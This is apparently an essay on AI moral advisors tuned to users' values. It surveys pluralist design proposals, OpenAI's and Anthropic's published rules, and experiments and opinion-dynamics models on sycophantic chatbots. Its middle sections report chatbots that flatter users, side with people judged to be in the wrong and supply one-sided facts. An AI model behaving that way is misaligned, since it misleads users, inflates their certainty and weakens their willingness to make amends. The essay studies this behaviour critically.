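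Giubilini and Savulescu justify the filters on practical grounds, so nobody has to settle first whether moral truth is objective. Western societies already enforce some respect, tolerance and protection of life, even on people whose moral systems reject these values, and the advisor would do the same. They accept that killing or stealing is sometimes right, for example to save someone from starvation. But they think such cases are very rare, and that a user who knows about the filters is no worse off than a person without an advisor.

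Even a filter on killing is not neutral, as the case of the siblings' father shows. Catholic teaching allows a family to refuse burdensome treatment that offers little hope, but it forbids giving a dying man a lethal dose. Many utilitarians see no moral difference between the two if the outcome is the same. Whoever writes the filter has to decide what counts as killing. If only the lethal dose counts, Maya's advisor can give its full answer and Tom's can't. If refusing treatment counts too, neither advisor can help when the siblings most want it. Families often face decisions like this about a relative's last days.

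In *Normative Moral Pluralism for AI*, Yaacov (2025) proposes a more elaborate design with two layers, which nobody has yet built. The universal layer is a "moral threshold" that every argument must pass before the system weighs it. A language model would learn the threshold partly from works of moral philosophy that reject relativism, and partly from cases where a respectable principle leads to an indefensible result. For instance, loyalty to compatriots is a real value, but it can become an excuse for discrimination. The model would learn to recognise the same pattern in new cases.

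The local layer adds the priorities of a culture, religion or profession and learns how members of that group weigh them. A country could put merit above equality, and people in a safe town could put privacy above security. But the threshold would exclude a preference for discriminating against a religious minority, or a claim that undocumented immigrants have no basic rights.

Yaacov's threshold does more than Giubilini and Savulescu's filters to explain how software could tell a local custom from a local injustice. It also limits what both siblings can choose. Yaacov says it should stop utilitarian reasoning from justifying killing one person for organs that would save five. It should also rule out refusing to sacrifice one person to save a million. Strict act utilitarians have to accept the organ killing if it really does the most good overall, and Catholic teaching forbids directly killing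 an innocent person however many it would save. So Tom and Maya could each choose only a version of their framework without its hardest commitments.

Many people would welcome that, but it would make moral reflection harder. Tom might give up strict utilitarianism if he saw that it could require killing someone for their organs. An advisor that removed the argument before he saw it would leave him more comfortable with his theory than he should be. Limiting what an advisor will help someone *do* doesn't have this effect, as long as the advisor can still discuss the argument.

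### Designing for permanent disagreement

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome…*, doubt that any set of universal principles can stand above local moralities. They draw on Michael Walzer's distinction between "thick" morality, the detailed code of a particular community, and "thin" principles such as fairness or avoiding harm. In their view, anyone who tries to write thin principles for AI always brings in assumptions from their own thick morality, for example in how they define killing.

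A group of researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind but writing in a personal capacity, argue that much research on giving AI human values depends on an "Axiom of Rational Convergence". This is the assumption that rational people with enough time and information, and without bias or coercion, would arrive at the same values. They compare it to Euclid's axiom about parallel lines, which mathematicians can replace to get a different, equally consistent geometry. Their own approach treats disagreement as permanent. They think societies hold together through courts, legislatures, conventions and habits of compromise, which work even when people obey out of self-interest or habit.

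They propose four principles for AI systems:

- **Context.** A system should know where it is and whom its answer affects. A mildly offensive joke may be fine from a comedy-writing assistant but not from technical support.
- **Community customization.** Communities should shape the norms of the systems they use, within the limits of the wider society.
- **Continual adaptation.** Systems should keep learning from approval and disapproval as norms change.
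- **Many centres of authority.** Users, app developers, platforms and regulators should each have a defined part in deciding what is appropriate.

Religious AI advisors already show what community customization can look like. The free-market think tank R Street Institute's *AI Safety Requires Pluralism, Not a Single Moral Operating System* describes Rebbe.io, a Jewish assistant that works from rabbinic sources. It will discuss dietary law in detail but won't recommend a kosher restaurant, because that would mix religious judgment with taste. Magisterium AI, a Catholic assistant, declines to speculate even on questions that divide the Church.

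Customization by a community is different from customization by a user. If Maya's Church sets her advisor's norms, she may have less say over them than she would with a general chatbot, and Catholics who dissent will have less still. The four principles also don't determine whose norms apply when one decision binds members of two communities, as the decision about the father does. Leibo and colleagues expect such conflicts, and give the example of a religious baker who refuses to make a cake for a same-sex wedding. The advisors alone would not resolve these conflicts, and Leibo and colleagues look to courts and negotiation to deal with them.

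Duettmann (2023), in *The Human-AI Reflective Equilibrium*, also warns against hoping for universal moral agreement. The paper describes a future in which diverse AI systems, separated by boundaries, watch one another and cooperate. This proposal has the same gap, because boundaries could work for the £10,000 but not for a decision about one man's treatment.

A more serious problem is that Leibo and colleagues largely reject the distinction between fact and opinion, because standards of evidence are also norms that differ between communities. The siblings' terms depend on that distinction, because a promise not to misstate the figures means little if Tom's community and Maya's can each decide what counts as evidence about malaria deaths. Leibo and colleagues do separate disputes that better information could resolve from disputes between incompatible values. An advisor would need to keep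 firmly to that separation, because people with different values can share rules much more easily if they can check the same numbers.

### The case that some frameworks are mistaken

The opposing view is that many moral disagreements are errors caused by bias, missing information or bad reasoning. Leibo and colleagues call this "mistake theory", a term from the blogger Scott Alexander. On this view, a company that gives every framework its own well-made advisor helps people stay wrong. Lang's complaint that generic advisors answer every doubt by defending the doctrine then becomes much more serious, because the doctrine may be hurting people.

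One of Leibo and colleagues' own examples supports this view. They point out that societies can function when people obey rules they dislike, and mention the US government's enforcement of desegregation after *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 Supreme Court ruling against segregated schools. But law, custom and force had also kept segregation stable for decades. Someone who cared only about keeping conflict down would have had a reason to leave it alone. The ruling is much easier to justify if we can say that segregationists were mistaken about what they owed their fellow citizens.

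Leibo and colleagues answer the charge of relativism by saying that researchers can study the mechanisms of coexistence rigorously, whatever people's norms are. That is true, but a rigorous study of how segregation kept the peace would not have shown what was wrong with it. They also treat the condemnation of extreme acts such as war crimes as a principle that people defend for the practical reason that it protects pluralism. This would give them some grounds to oppose segregation, which excluded people from shared institutions, but fewer grounds to oppose a peaceful community's cruelty to some of its own members.

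Their evidence against convergence is also weaker than it looks. They observe that some disagreements persist despite more education, information and time to think. But no society has come close to the axiom's ideal conditions, so these disagreements don't refute it. Freivogel's simulations are better evidence, though a defender of mistake theory can reply that coherence isn't enough to find the truth.

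Mistake theory has a practical weakness of its own, because someone has to identify the mistakes. R Street Institute makes the best argument for caution, which is that a single flaw in a moral code shared by every system can spread through billions of conversations, while a variety of systems limits the damage. This is a reason to keep several frameworks available even if only one is true, but not to shield any of them from criticism, because variety helps correct errors only if people can compare frameworks and leave the worse ones. A society can let Tom be a strict utilitarian, for example, without giving him software that hides the objections to utilitarianism.

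### What two AI companies let users change

For most users, an AI company writes the shared limits. OpenAI publishes its rules in its Model Spec. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), no user or app developer can override the "hard rules". These mostly forbid behaviour, such as helping with a bomb, that could contribute to catastrophe, cause direct physical harm, break the law or undermine the order in which instructions take priority. Everything else is a default that users or developers can override. A user who asks for a humorous insult, for example, overrides a default against abuse.

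Users can change the model's point of view within these limits, so Tom can have a utilitarian advisor and Maya a Catholic one. The model can adjust its tone based on hints, but it should give up truthfulness or objectivity only on an explicit instruction. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, which goes through the February 2025 version rule by rule, lists "Do not lie" as a user-level rule. OpenAI requires an explicit instruction so that a change of factual stance is transparent, but it is transparent only to the person who gives the instruction. If Tom tells his advisor to assume that nets save twice as many lives as they do, Maya sees only the recommendation.

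OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced the current version of the Model Spec, dated October 2026, which organises the rules around five values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists these as following people's intentions, limiting harm, being honest and open, supporting people's ability to choose for themselves, and taking care over those affected. The company still sets the boundaries within which developers and users direct the model. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice, so the division between hard rules and defaults has probably changed little.

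Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, has a similar structure but relies more on the model's judgment. It includes a short list of "hard constraints" that no instruction can override, such as bans on helping to make weapons that could kill large numbers of people and on helping a group seize illegitimate power over society. Businesses and users can adjust many other behaviours. Where moral traditions disagree, the model is meant to favour strands that stress cooperation, compromise and fair terms for living together, which is close to what Rawls and Gray were looking for.

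The two companies differ most over honesty. Honesty isn't one of Anthropic's hard constraints, but it is almost one, and Anthropic expects Claude basically never to lie to anyone it talks to. Answering from within a framework doesn't count as lying if the context makes the framework clear, so Claude can explain what Catholic teaching requires without believing it. The honesty rule makes it harder for Tom to get false figures from Claude and present them as sincere advice, but it covers only what Claude itself asserts. If Tom asks for help with a misleading letter to his sister, under the constitution this is a question about harm, which Claude has to weigh. So neither company guarantees the term that matters most to Maya, though both give the siblings a reasonable starting point.

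### Who should set the limits

OpenAI is reluctant to take on this role. It writes that it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level" if it trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society. Yet its defaults also involve moral decisions. In one of its examples, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company. The model should provide the plan, and it breaks OpenAI's rules if it emphasises the need to justify the business ethically. A Catholic or utilitarian adviser would surely raise the millions of deaths from smoking. Leaving them out isn't neutral, though it may be right for a general assistant that people use for work.

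Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change to the Spec, dozens of employees have written parts of it, and the company collects comments from the public. Staff from several departments approve the final text. This process is more open than a private rulebook, but users have no vote. One of the Spec's three stated goals is to protect the company's own licence to operate, and limits written for that purpose will tend to follow what regulators and newspapers object to, which may differ from what is wrong.

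The other candidates also have drawbacks. Giubilini and Savulescu's experts would know the arguments, but someone has to choose the experts, and a panel of Catholic theologians would define killing differently from a panel of utilitarians. Yaacov's philosophical library contains both views, and he leaves open whether experts or ordinary people should guide the local layer.

The R Street Institute would rely mainly on the law, which can restrict what AI systems do without imposing one morality on them. Legislators at least answer to voters. But laws on assisted dying differ from country to country, and the law permits a great deal that almost everyone thinks is wrong, such as ordinary cruelty within a family. Leibo and colleagues propose dividing authority among many bodies, which makes it harder for any one of them to impose its view, but also harder for users to find out who is responsible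 for a limit they object to.

Leibo and colleagues are right that no limits are neutral, but limits don't have to be neutral to be fair. Gaus and Vallier's test is more useful because it turns on whether each user has a good reason, by their own standards, to accept a limit rather than have none. A ban on helping with mass murder passes under nearly every framework anyone would offer. A rule against misleading another user's family would probably pass too, since Catholics, Kantians and most utilitarians have reasons to want it, and everyone is sometimes the person who could be misled. A filter that silences one side of the debate about assisted dying fails.

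The test won't satisfy people whose framework tells them to dominate everyone else, because only surrender would satisfy them. For everyone else, it favours a short list of published limits, mostly on what advisors help people do to others, and it favours letting an advisor explain an argument that it won't help anyone act on. If the law where the siblings live forbids assisted dying, Tom's advisor can refuse to help arrange it and still tell him why some utilitarians think the law is wrong. Maya can read the same answer.

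## What agreeable moral advice does to the person who receives it

An advisor can respect every shared limit and still leave its user more certain of what they already thought. If people with different advisors harden into moral camps, the process probably starts this way, with one person and an advisor that shares their values. Much depends on how the advisor responds when its user is in the wrong.

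### Sharing someone's values without taking their side

Suppose Maya loses her temper with Tom over the £10,000, hangs up on him and doesn't ring back for two weeks. She then asks her Catholic advisor whether she did anything wrong. An advisor that reasons faithfully from Catholic teaching will probably give her an unwelcome answer. In Matthew's Gospel, Jesus says that anyone who brings a gift to the altar and remembers that their brother has something against them should leave the gift there and make peace with him first. A sycophantic advisor, one that agrees with or flatters its user more than the case warrants, might tell her that she was standing up for the poor and quote a pope in support.

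Both answers sound Catholic, so Maya can't tell from the vocabulary which kind of advisor she has. She could find out by starting a new conversation and describing the quarrel with the roles reversed, as if Tom had hung up on her. A faithful advisor should judge the act the same way whoever did it, while a sycophantic one will side with whoever is asking.

Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, imagine advisors that correct people who are about to act against their declared values. They warn that even good advice can leave people worse at moral reasoning, so they prefer advisors that ask questions. Someone who simply accepts an advisor's verdicts gains no understanding that would help them without it, just as someone who follows a satnav everywhere never learns the way. A faithful advisor also argues from its user's premises, so it could correct Maya's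 conduct for years without giving her any reason to doubt her framework. Experiments have mostly examined the simpler case of a chatbot telling people that they are right.

### Advice about quarrels

In a 2023 study, Sebastian Krügel, Andreas Ostermaier and Matthias Uhl showed people ChatGPT's advice on trolley cases. The advice sometimes favoured sacrificing one person to save five and sometimes opposed it. Participants shifted their judgments towards whichever advice they read and underestimated its influence.

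Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied a situation closer to Maya's in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first found that 11 models explicitly approved of what a user had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did. The models also sided with the poster in 51% of 2,000 Reddit posts where readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong.

They then ran three experiments. In two of them, people imagined they had posted about one of four conflicts from the forum and read a single reply. They didn't know that the forum's readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. In the third, people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight turns. Each person was randomly assigned to receive approval or disapproval. The table shows how much higher or lower the approval group scored than the disapproval group on scales from 1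 to 7.

| Experiment | People | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, reply in a warm or machine-like style | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined conflict, reply apparently from a person or an AI | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Own conflict, live conversation | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received disapproving replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approving ones. Neither the style of the reply nor its apparent source significantly affected how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. The approving replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may explain part of the effect.

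These are large differences for such short exchanges, but they don't show what an agreeable chatbot does compared with an even-handed one. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), one chatbot in the live conversations was instructed to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as unreasonable, unjustified and morally unacceptable. Much of the gap could therefore come from people whom the second chatbot had condemned. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral group, and explain that people often took "neutral" replies as approval. Nobody knew who had been at fault in the situations discussed in the live conversations either, so some of the people who became more willing to apologise may not have been at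 fault.

A warning doesn't seem to help much. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict with the approving chatbot. Some saw a banner throughout the conversation warning that the chatbot might validate them even when they were wrong. The banner made people trust the chatbot slightly less, but had no clear effect on how right they felt or how willing they were to make amends. The results don't rule out that the banner made people feel slightly less right, by up to about a fifth of a standard deviation (a measure of how much people's answers vary). Because everyone used the approving chatbot, the study also doesn't show how strongly the chatbot influenced them.

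### A neutral comparison and three weeks of use

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) supplied the missing comparison with a neutral chatbot, which presented several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. In one experiment, 1,099 people discussed a conflict with either this chatbot or a sycophantic one. Those who used the sycophantic chatbot did not blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than those who used the neutral one.

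The same researchers also followed 1,364 US adults for three weeks. Most had 12 conversations with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, and the rest had none. The topics included ending a friendship and refusing to help someone, where thoughtless approval could do harm. Users of the sycophantic chatbot ended up no less intellectually humble and no more certain of their views than users of the neutral one, and they didn't rate themselves more favourably against the average person. They were, however, more certain than users of the challenging one.

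This adds to the suspicion that disapproval produced part of the effect in the earlier experiments. It doesn't refute those experiments, because the three-week study didn't focus on whether people felt they were in the right or wanted to repair a relationship. Its clearest effects were on how people saw others. On 7-point scales, users of the sycophantic chatbot were less satisfied with their social lives than users of the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70), and their preference for advice from friends and family over the chatbot's was 0.37 points weaker, though they didn't spend less time with other people.

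In another experiment, 592 people discussed a personal problem with one of the two chatbots and then thought about raising it with a friend, partner or relative. Those who had used the sycophantic chatbot expected to need more effort to make that person understand, and felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough.

All these effects are small, but they matter for whether moral camps form, because people are most likely to hear a different moral view from other people. If Maya feels that her advisor has already understood her, she has less reason to call Tom. The effects might also grow with longer use. The chatbots in the three-week study kept no memory of earlier conversations, but an advisor that knows its user's values normally would.

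### One-sided facts

Judging your own behaviour in a quarrel is different from holding an opinion about public policy. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) measured political attitudes in three experiments with 3,285 people. In the first, participants briefly discussed gun control with a chatbot that validated their opinion, one that challenged it, or one with no special instructions. A control group talked to a chatbot about cats and dogs. The second experiment covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

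Iyer (2025), in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*, reports that the validating chatbot made attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and people 4.04 points more certain, while the challenging one made attitudes 2.28 points less extreme. The chatbot with no special instructions had no significant effect on extremity. These are small changes after brief conversations, and they are hard to interpret. Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?*, point out that someone who moves towards the middle of an attitude scale may have reconsidered, grown tired, or deferred to a chatbot that sounded authoritative. Someone who moves towards the end of the scale could have done so for similar reasons.

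*Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) explains how the third experiment tested the effects of flattery and facts separately. Some of the validating and challenging chatbots gave facts about the topic, while others only validated or disagreed. One-sided facts were the main reason attitudes became more extreme, and validation was the main reason people enjoyed the conversation. *AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026) reports a similar pattern for attitudes to ranked-choice voting, in which voters rank candidates in order of preference. Biased information had a strong effect, and a sycophantic tone had a smaller one.

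Even a faithful advisor has this problem, because its user's values determine which facts it looks up. Tom's advisor could make him more certain about the nets without flattering him.

People also narrow the search themselves. In 2024, Nikhil Sharma, Q. Vera Liao and Ziang Xiao found that people asked more one-sided questions when they searched with a conversational AI than with an ordinary search engine. The bias was worse when the AI voiced an opinion that matched the person's own.

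### Why selected evidence misleads careful people

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, show that one-sided evidence can mislead even someone who reasons perfectly. In their game, players try to discover a rule about sets of three numbers, starting from the example 2-4-6. The rule is that all three numbers must be even, but many other rules also fit the example.

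Suppose a player thinks two rules are equally likely, "any even numbers" and "even numbers that go up by two", and guesses the second. A chatbot that picks examples to fit this guess might offer 8-10-12, which both rules allow. If the narrow rule allows 10 sequences and the broad rule allows 1,000, that sequence is 100 times more likely under the narrow rule. A player who assumes the chatbot ignored their guess should then be 99% sure of the narrow rule, which is wrong.

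In general, after seeing a new piece of evidence *d*, a rational person updates their belief in a hypothesis *h* by the formula

p(*h* | *d*) ∝ p(*d* | *h*) × p(*h*)

where p(*h*) is how likely they thought the hypothesis was before, and p(*d* | *h*) is how likely the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true. This works if the evidence comes from the world. A sycophantic chatbot instead generates evidence from the person's guess, so the person counts the guess as support for itself. Someone who had guessed the broad rule would also become surer of it, and would be right only by luck. Batista and Griffiths prove that the average belief across all such people stays where it began, even though each person grows more certain.

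They tested this with 557 people, who each played three rounds with a version of GPT-5.1.

| The chatbot's instructions | Players who found the rule |
|---|---|
| Offer random even sequences | 29.5% |
| Offer sequences that contradict the player's guess | 14.1% |
| Praise the player's thinking, with no instructions about sequences | 11.8% |
| Offer sequences that fit the player's guess | 8.4% |
| No special instructions | 5.9% |

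The chatbot with no special instructions did no better than the one that deliberately confirmed players' guesses, and it inflated their confidence about as much. The chatbot that praised players did slightly better than both, so praise was not the main problem.

The result should still apply to the facts behind a moral decision, such as what each charity achieves, even though a number game has a right answer and moral arguments are not random samples from anything. If Tom knows that his advisor selects facts according to his values, he can allow for that. But he may mistakenly treat the selection as neutral, since participants in Rathje and colleagues' experiments tended to see the validating chatbot as unbiased.

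### Is an agreeable chatbot worse than no advice?

The strongest evidence against these worries comes from Conlon and Schwardmann's *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026). About 1,500 US adults each made ten decisions from a set of 30. Several were moral, such as how much of $3 to send to a stranger, or how much of a contest winner's prize to give to the loser. After saying which way they leaned, participants either decided straight away or first talked to a chatbot for about three minutes. In some conversations the chatbot behaved much like ChatGPT, and in others it had instructions to help participants feel confident about their leaning.

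The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, since 62% of the considerations it raised supported the participant's leaning. Yet it brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together. The gap between their average choices shrank by 0.22 standard deviations, about a fifth of the gap between people who decided without a chatbot. The effect on moral decisions was not significantly different from the effect on other decisions. With the more sycophantic chatbot, the share of supporting considerations rose to 77%, and the gap was about the same as with no chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann also asked 249 researchers to predict the effect of a sycophantic chatbot, and 82% expected it to push people further apart.

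This is probably because even a sycophantic chatbot gives people information they lacked. The ordinary chatbot still devoted more than a third of its considerations to the other side, and people who expect flattery can discount it. The gap shrank more among people who used AI at least weekly than among less frequent users, which is consistent with this explanation.

These results fit the earlier ones better than they seem to. Cheng and colleagues and Rathje and colleagues compared a chatbot that agreed with people to one that opposed them, and found that agreement left people surer of themselves. Conlon and Schwardmann also found that more agreement kept people closer to their starting positions. But they also compared each chatbot with receiving no advice, and found that the ordinary one did some good. Rathje and colleagues' chatbot with no special instructions didn't make attitudes significantly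 more extreme either. So the mild sycophancy of an ordinary chatbot may do less harm than many researchers expect, while stronger sycophancy can cancel out the benefit of asking for advice.

The decisions involved small sums and strangers, and nobody's pride was at stake, as Maya's would be after a quarrel with her brother. The participants also all used the same two models, so people who leaned in opposite directions could hear many of the same considerations. Maya's and Tom's advisors would draw on different frameworks, and each might leave out the considerations that would have brought the siblings closer.

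### Chosen values remain untested

People did not choose the values a chatbot reasoned from in any of these experiments. Cheng and colleagues and the warning-label study measured moral judgments about people's own conduct. Rathje and colleagues and *AI-Supported Information Seeking* measured political attitudes. Conlon and Schwardmann measured choices, some of them moral. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues came closest to offering a choice of advisor when they let 500 people try a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot and pick one to continue with. But those people chose a style, and an advisor can apply Catholic teaching, for example, in any of the three styles.

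So even for a single person, nobody has tested whether an advisor with user-chosen values makes its user more certain, less willing to make amends or less curious about other views. Maya might accept correction from an advisor that speaks for her Church when she would ignore it from an ordinary chatbot. But she might also believe flattery more readily if it comes with a quotation from a pope. Cheng and colleagues found that approval had a stronger effect on people who thought its source was objective, which gives some support to the second possibility.

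A good experiment would vary the framework and the agreeableness separately. It could give Catholics who have quarrelled with someone a faithful Catholic advisor, a sycophantic Catholic advisor or an ordinary chatbot, and compare how many in each group later make peace.

### Why providers supply agreement

People tend to like agreeable advice. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants rated approving replies 9–15% higher in quality than disapproving ones, and said they were about 13% more likely to use the same source again. When Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues offered their three styles, 54.6% of people picked the sycophantic chatbot, often because they felt it understood them best. Those who picked the challenging one were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), users rated an objective chatbot 3.66 for respect on average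 and a strongly sycophantic one 4.47.

This gives companies two reasons to make their models agree with users, because they train the models partly on users' ratings and want users to come back. Cheng and colleagues conclude that market forces alone are unlikely to solve the problem.

But the demand for agreement has limits. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want to use it again. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, people exchanged about as many messages with the objective chatbot as with the strongly sycophantic one. Conlon and Schwardmann also sent their participants' opening messages to 102 other models, including the leading ones of September 2026. Every model gave more support than opposition, but the results showed no upward trend since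 2024. Too much agreement can also backfire, as it did in 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT after users complained that it flattered them. Companies therefore seem to have a reason to keep their models agreeable, but not to keep making them more agreeable.

Letting users choose an advisor's values could change these incentives. MIT's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* suggests that knowing more about a user can itself increase sycophancy. If Maya dislikes the advice she gets, she could also switch to a Catholic advisor that never tells her to ring her brother. But users who trust their Church's judgment above their own have a reason to prefer an advisor that corrects them. An organisation that exists to teach Catholic doctrine also has less reason to soften it than a company that depends on subscriptions.

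## How groups with different advisors drift together or apart

Nobody takes their moral views from an advisor alone. Maya also talks to Tom, to her parish and to people at work, and each of them may have an advisor too. The experiments on agreeable chatbots followed people one at a time, so they can't show what happens when a population listens both to advisors and to each other. Researchers study that with mathematical models of how opinions spread, the best known of which are decades older than chatbots.

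### Why averaging doesn't always end in agreement

The statistician Morris DeGroot published one of the simplest models of how opinions spread in 1974. Each person's opinion is a number, and in every round each person replaces it with a weighted average of the opinions of the people they listen to. If everyone can influence everyone else, even indirectly, the group normally ends up with a single opinion. The model predicts far more agreement than real societies show.

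Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen attributed lasting disagreement to stubbornness. In their 1990 model, people average their neighbours' current opinions with their own original one, so they move closer but usually stop short of agreeing. In Rainer Hegselmann and Ulrich Krause's 2002 model, people average only the opinions within a certain distance of their own, called the confidence threshold. *Opinion Dynamics* (2025) explains that this is essentially DeGroot's model with the threshold added.

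Suppose five people hold the opinions 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 1, and each listens only to people whose opinions are within a set threshold of their own. With a threshold of 0.25, the person at 0.4 ignores the person at 0.8, and after two rounds there are two groups, at 0.2 and 0.9. With a threshold of 0.5, those two listen to each other, and all five eventually agree at about 0.46. According to *On the Convergence of an Opinion-Action Coevolution Model with Bounded Confidence* (2026), this kind of model always settles, and any two people then either agree completely or differ by more than the threshold, so separate groups no longer influence each other.

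### Two siblings and two advisors

An invented example, much simpler than the published models, shows what advisors can add. Let each sibling's view be the share of the £10,000 they would give to mosquito nets, so 0 means everything goes to the hostel and 1 means everything goes to the nets. In each round, both siblings consider their own advisor's position and the average of their two current views. If λ is the weight they give the advisor, then

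next view = λ × advisor's position + (1 − λ) × average of both views

Suppose Maya's advisor always recommends 0 and Tom's always recommends 1. The average is the same for both siblings, so only the advisors keep them apart, and the gap between them equals λ from the first round on. With λ = 0.3, they settle at 0.35 and 0.65, so Maya would give the nets £3,500 and Tom would give them £6,500. More talk won't bring them closer while their advisors keep making the same recommendations.

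A personalised advisor might instead recommend whatever its user already thinks. The advisors are then as far apart as the siblings, so each round multiplies the gap by λ. A gap of 0.6 falls to 0.18, then to 0.054, and eventually vanishes. Oddly, this brings the siblings into agreement, which advisors that stick to their principles don't do.

An advisor could also exaggerate its user's distance from an even split, multiplying it by *k*. Each round would multiply the siblings' gap by λ*k*, so the gap would grow only if λ*k* is more than 1. With λ = 0.3, the advisor would have to exaggerate more than threefold. Even then, the gap would stop growing at 0.3, because no advisor can recommend giving away more than all the money.

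These results change if the siblings stop talking and each averages only their own view with their advisor's. The table shows where they end up if λ is 0.3 and they start at 0.2 and 0.8, a gap of 0.6.

| What each advisor recommends | Final gap if the siblings keep talking | Final gap if they stop |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0 to Maya, always 1 to Tom | 0.3 | 1 |
| Whatever its user thinks | 0 | 0.6 |
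| Twice its user's distance from an even split | 0 | 1 |
| Four times that distance | 0.3 | 1 |

If the siblings have no contact, any exaggeration by their advisors drives them to opposite extremes, because nothing pulls them back. In this example, whether they talk matters more than how far their advisors slant the advice. So even the small loss of interest in other people's advice that Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues found could matter.

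Talking helps less if people talk only to those who already agree with them. Suppose Maya is at 0.3, a friend from her parish is at 0.4, and both advisors double their user's distance from an even split. After one round, Maya is at 0.275 and her friend is at 0.335. They have moved closer together, but both have become more extreme. If they hear nobody else, both will end up wanting to give everything to the hostel.

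### How much weight advisors get

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), a chatbot argued against its users' views on universal basic income whenever the conversation allowed, but this moved their attitudes by only 0.034 standard deviations over eight weeks. A passing remark in a conversation about something else is weak persuasion, and many people avoid political topics when they can. The effect could be larger for a moral advisor, because its users have asked for its opinion.

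Slow change also doesn't guarantee a small final gap. If the siblings moved only a hundredth of the way towards their next view in each round, they would still finish 0.3 apart, but much later. The gap depends on how much weight they give their advisors compared with each other, which an experiment on chatbots alone can't measure.

Conlon and Schwardmann found that participants' choices converged even though they never talked to each other. In the siblings' example, advisors that mirror or exaggerate their users' views could not produce convergence among people who don't talk. An ordinary chatbot must therefore also pull its users towards some common position, and choices converged more when the chatbot stated more objective facts. Advisors with different frameworks may pull their users less towards a common position.

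### Assistants that remember who people were

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) simulates 1,000 people who each have a personal assistant. In the simulation, three main forces change a person's values: their neighbours, their assistant, and the rewards of adapting to slowly changing circumstances. The assistant keeps updating its estimate of its user's values, but the estimate is always a little out of date, so the assistant pulls its user back towards their earlier values.

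Everyone in the model lags somewhat behind changing circumstances. For one person with an assistant, the assistant multiplies the lag by

1 + α / *r*

where α is how strongly it pulls and *r* is how quickly it updates its estimate. In the main simulations both were 0.1, which would double the lag. If the assistant pulled four times as hard, the lag would be five times what it would be without an assistant. A person can also fall into a "trust trap", in which they go on relying on the assistant because it agrees with them, although both are out of step with the world.

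But the assistants don't create lasting camps. Once circumstances stop changing, their estimates catch up with their users and the pull disappears, much as the mirroring advisors let Maya and Tom agree. Tomašev and colleagues worry more about the opposite outcome, "normative mode collapse", in which strong social ties merge communities with different needs into an average that suits none of them. A developer who writes the same values into every assistant can cause a similar effect even where social ties are weak.

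As a remedy, they propose that an assistant reduce its influence on a user whose values no longer fit the community's circumstances. This works in the model because every community has a best set of values for its circumstances, and the assistant can tell how far its user's values are from that set. Maya and Tom disagree about which values are best, so their advisors would have no agreed way to tell which sibling is further from them.

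### The Lock-in Hypothesis

In that model, each assistant learns only from its own users. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) considers a single AI that learns from everybody, and suggests that people and AI can reinforce each other's beliefs until a population settles permanently on a false one.

In their formal model, *N* − 1 users try to estimate some quantity from noisy observations of their own. The AI combines all their beliefs and reports the result, and each user treats the report as independent evidence although it partly repeats what they told the AI. They become more confident than they should be, the AI learns from their inflated confidence, and the cycle repeats. Let *a* be the AI's trust in each user and *b* each user's trust in the AI, where 1 means trusting a source as much as oneself. If

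(*N* − 1) × *a* × *b* > 1

the group is certain to lock in a false value. Otherwise it finds the true one. With 100 users, *a* and *b* only have to exceed 0.1. Qiu and colleagues add that larger groups don't automatically cross the line, because people tend to trust each source less as a group grows.

They also ran a simulation in which 100 copies of a small language model played people with opinions on topics such as population decline. The copies repeatedly consulted an "authority" but were not told that its views came from their own. Their opinions varied at first but converged near one end of the scale on all four topics. However, the copies were instructed to trust the authority and received no new evidence.

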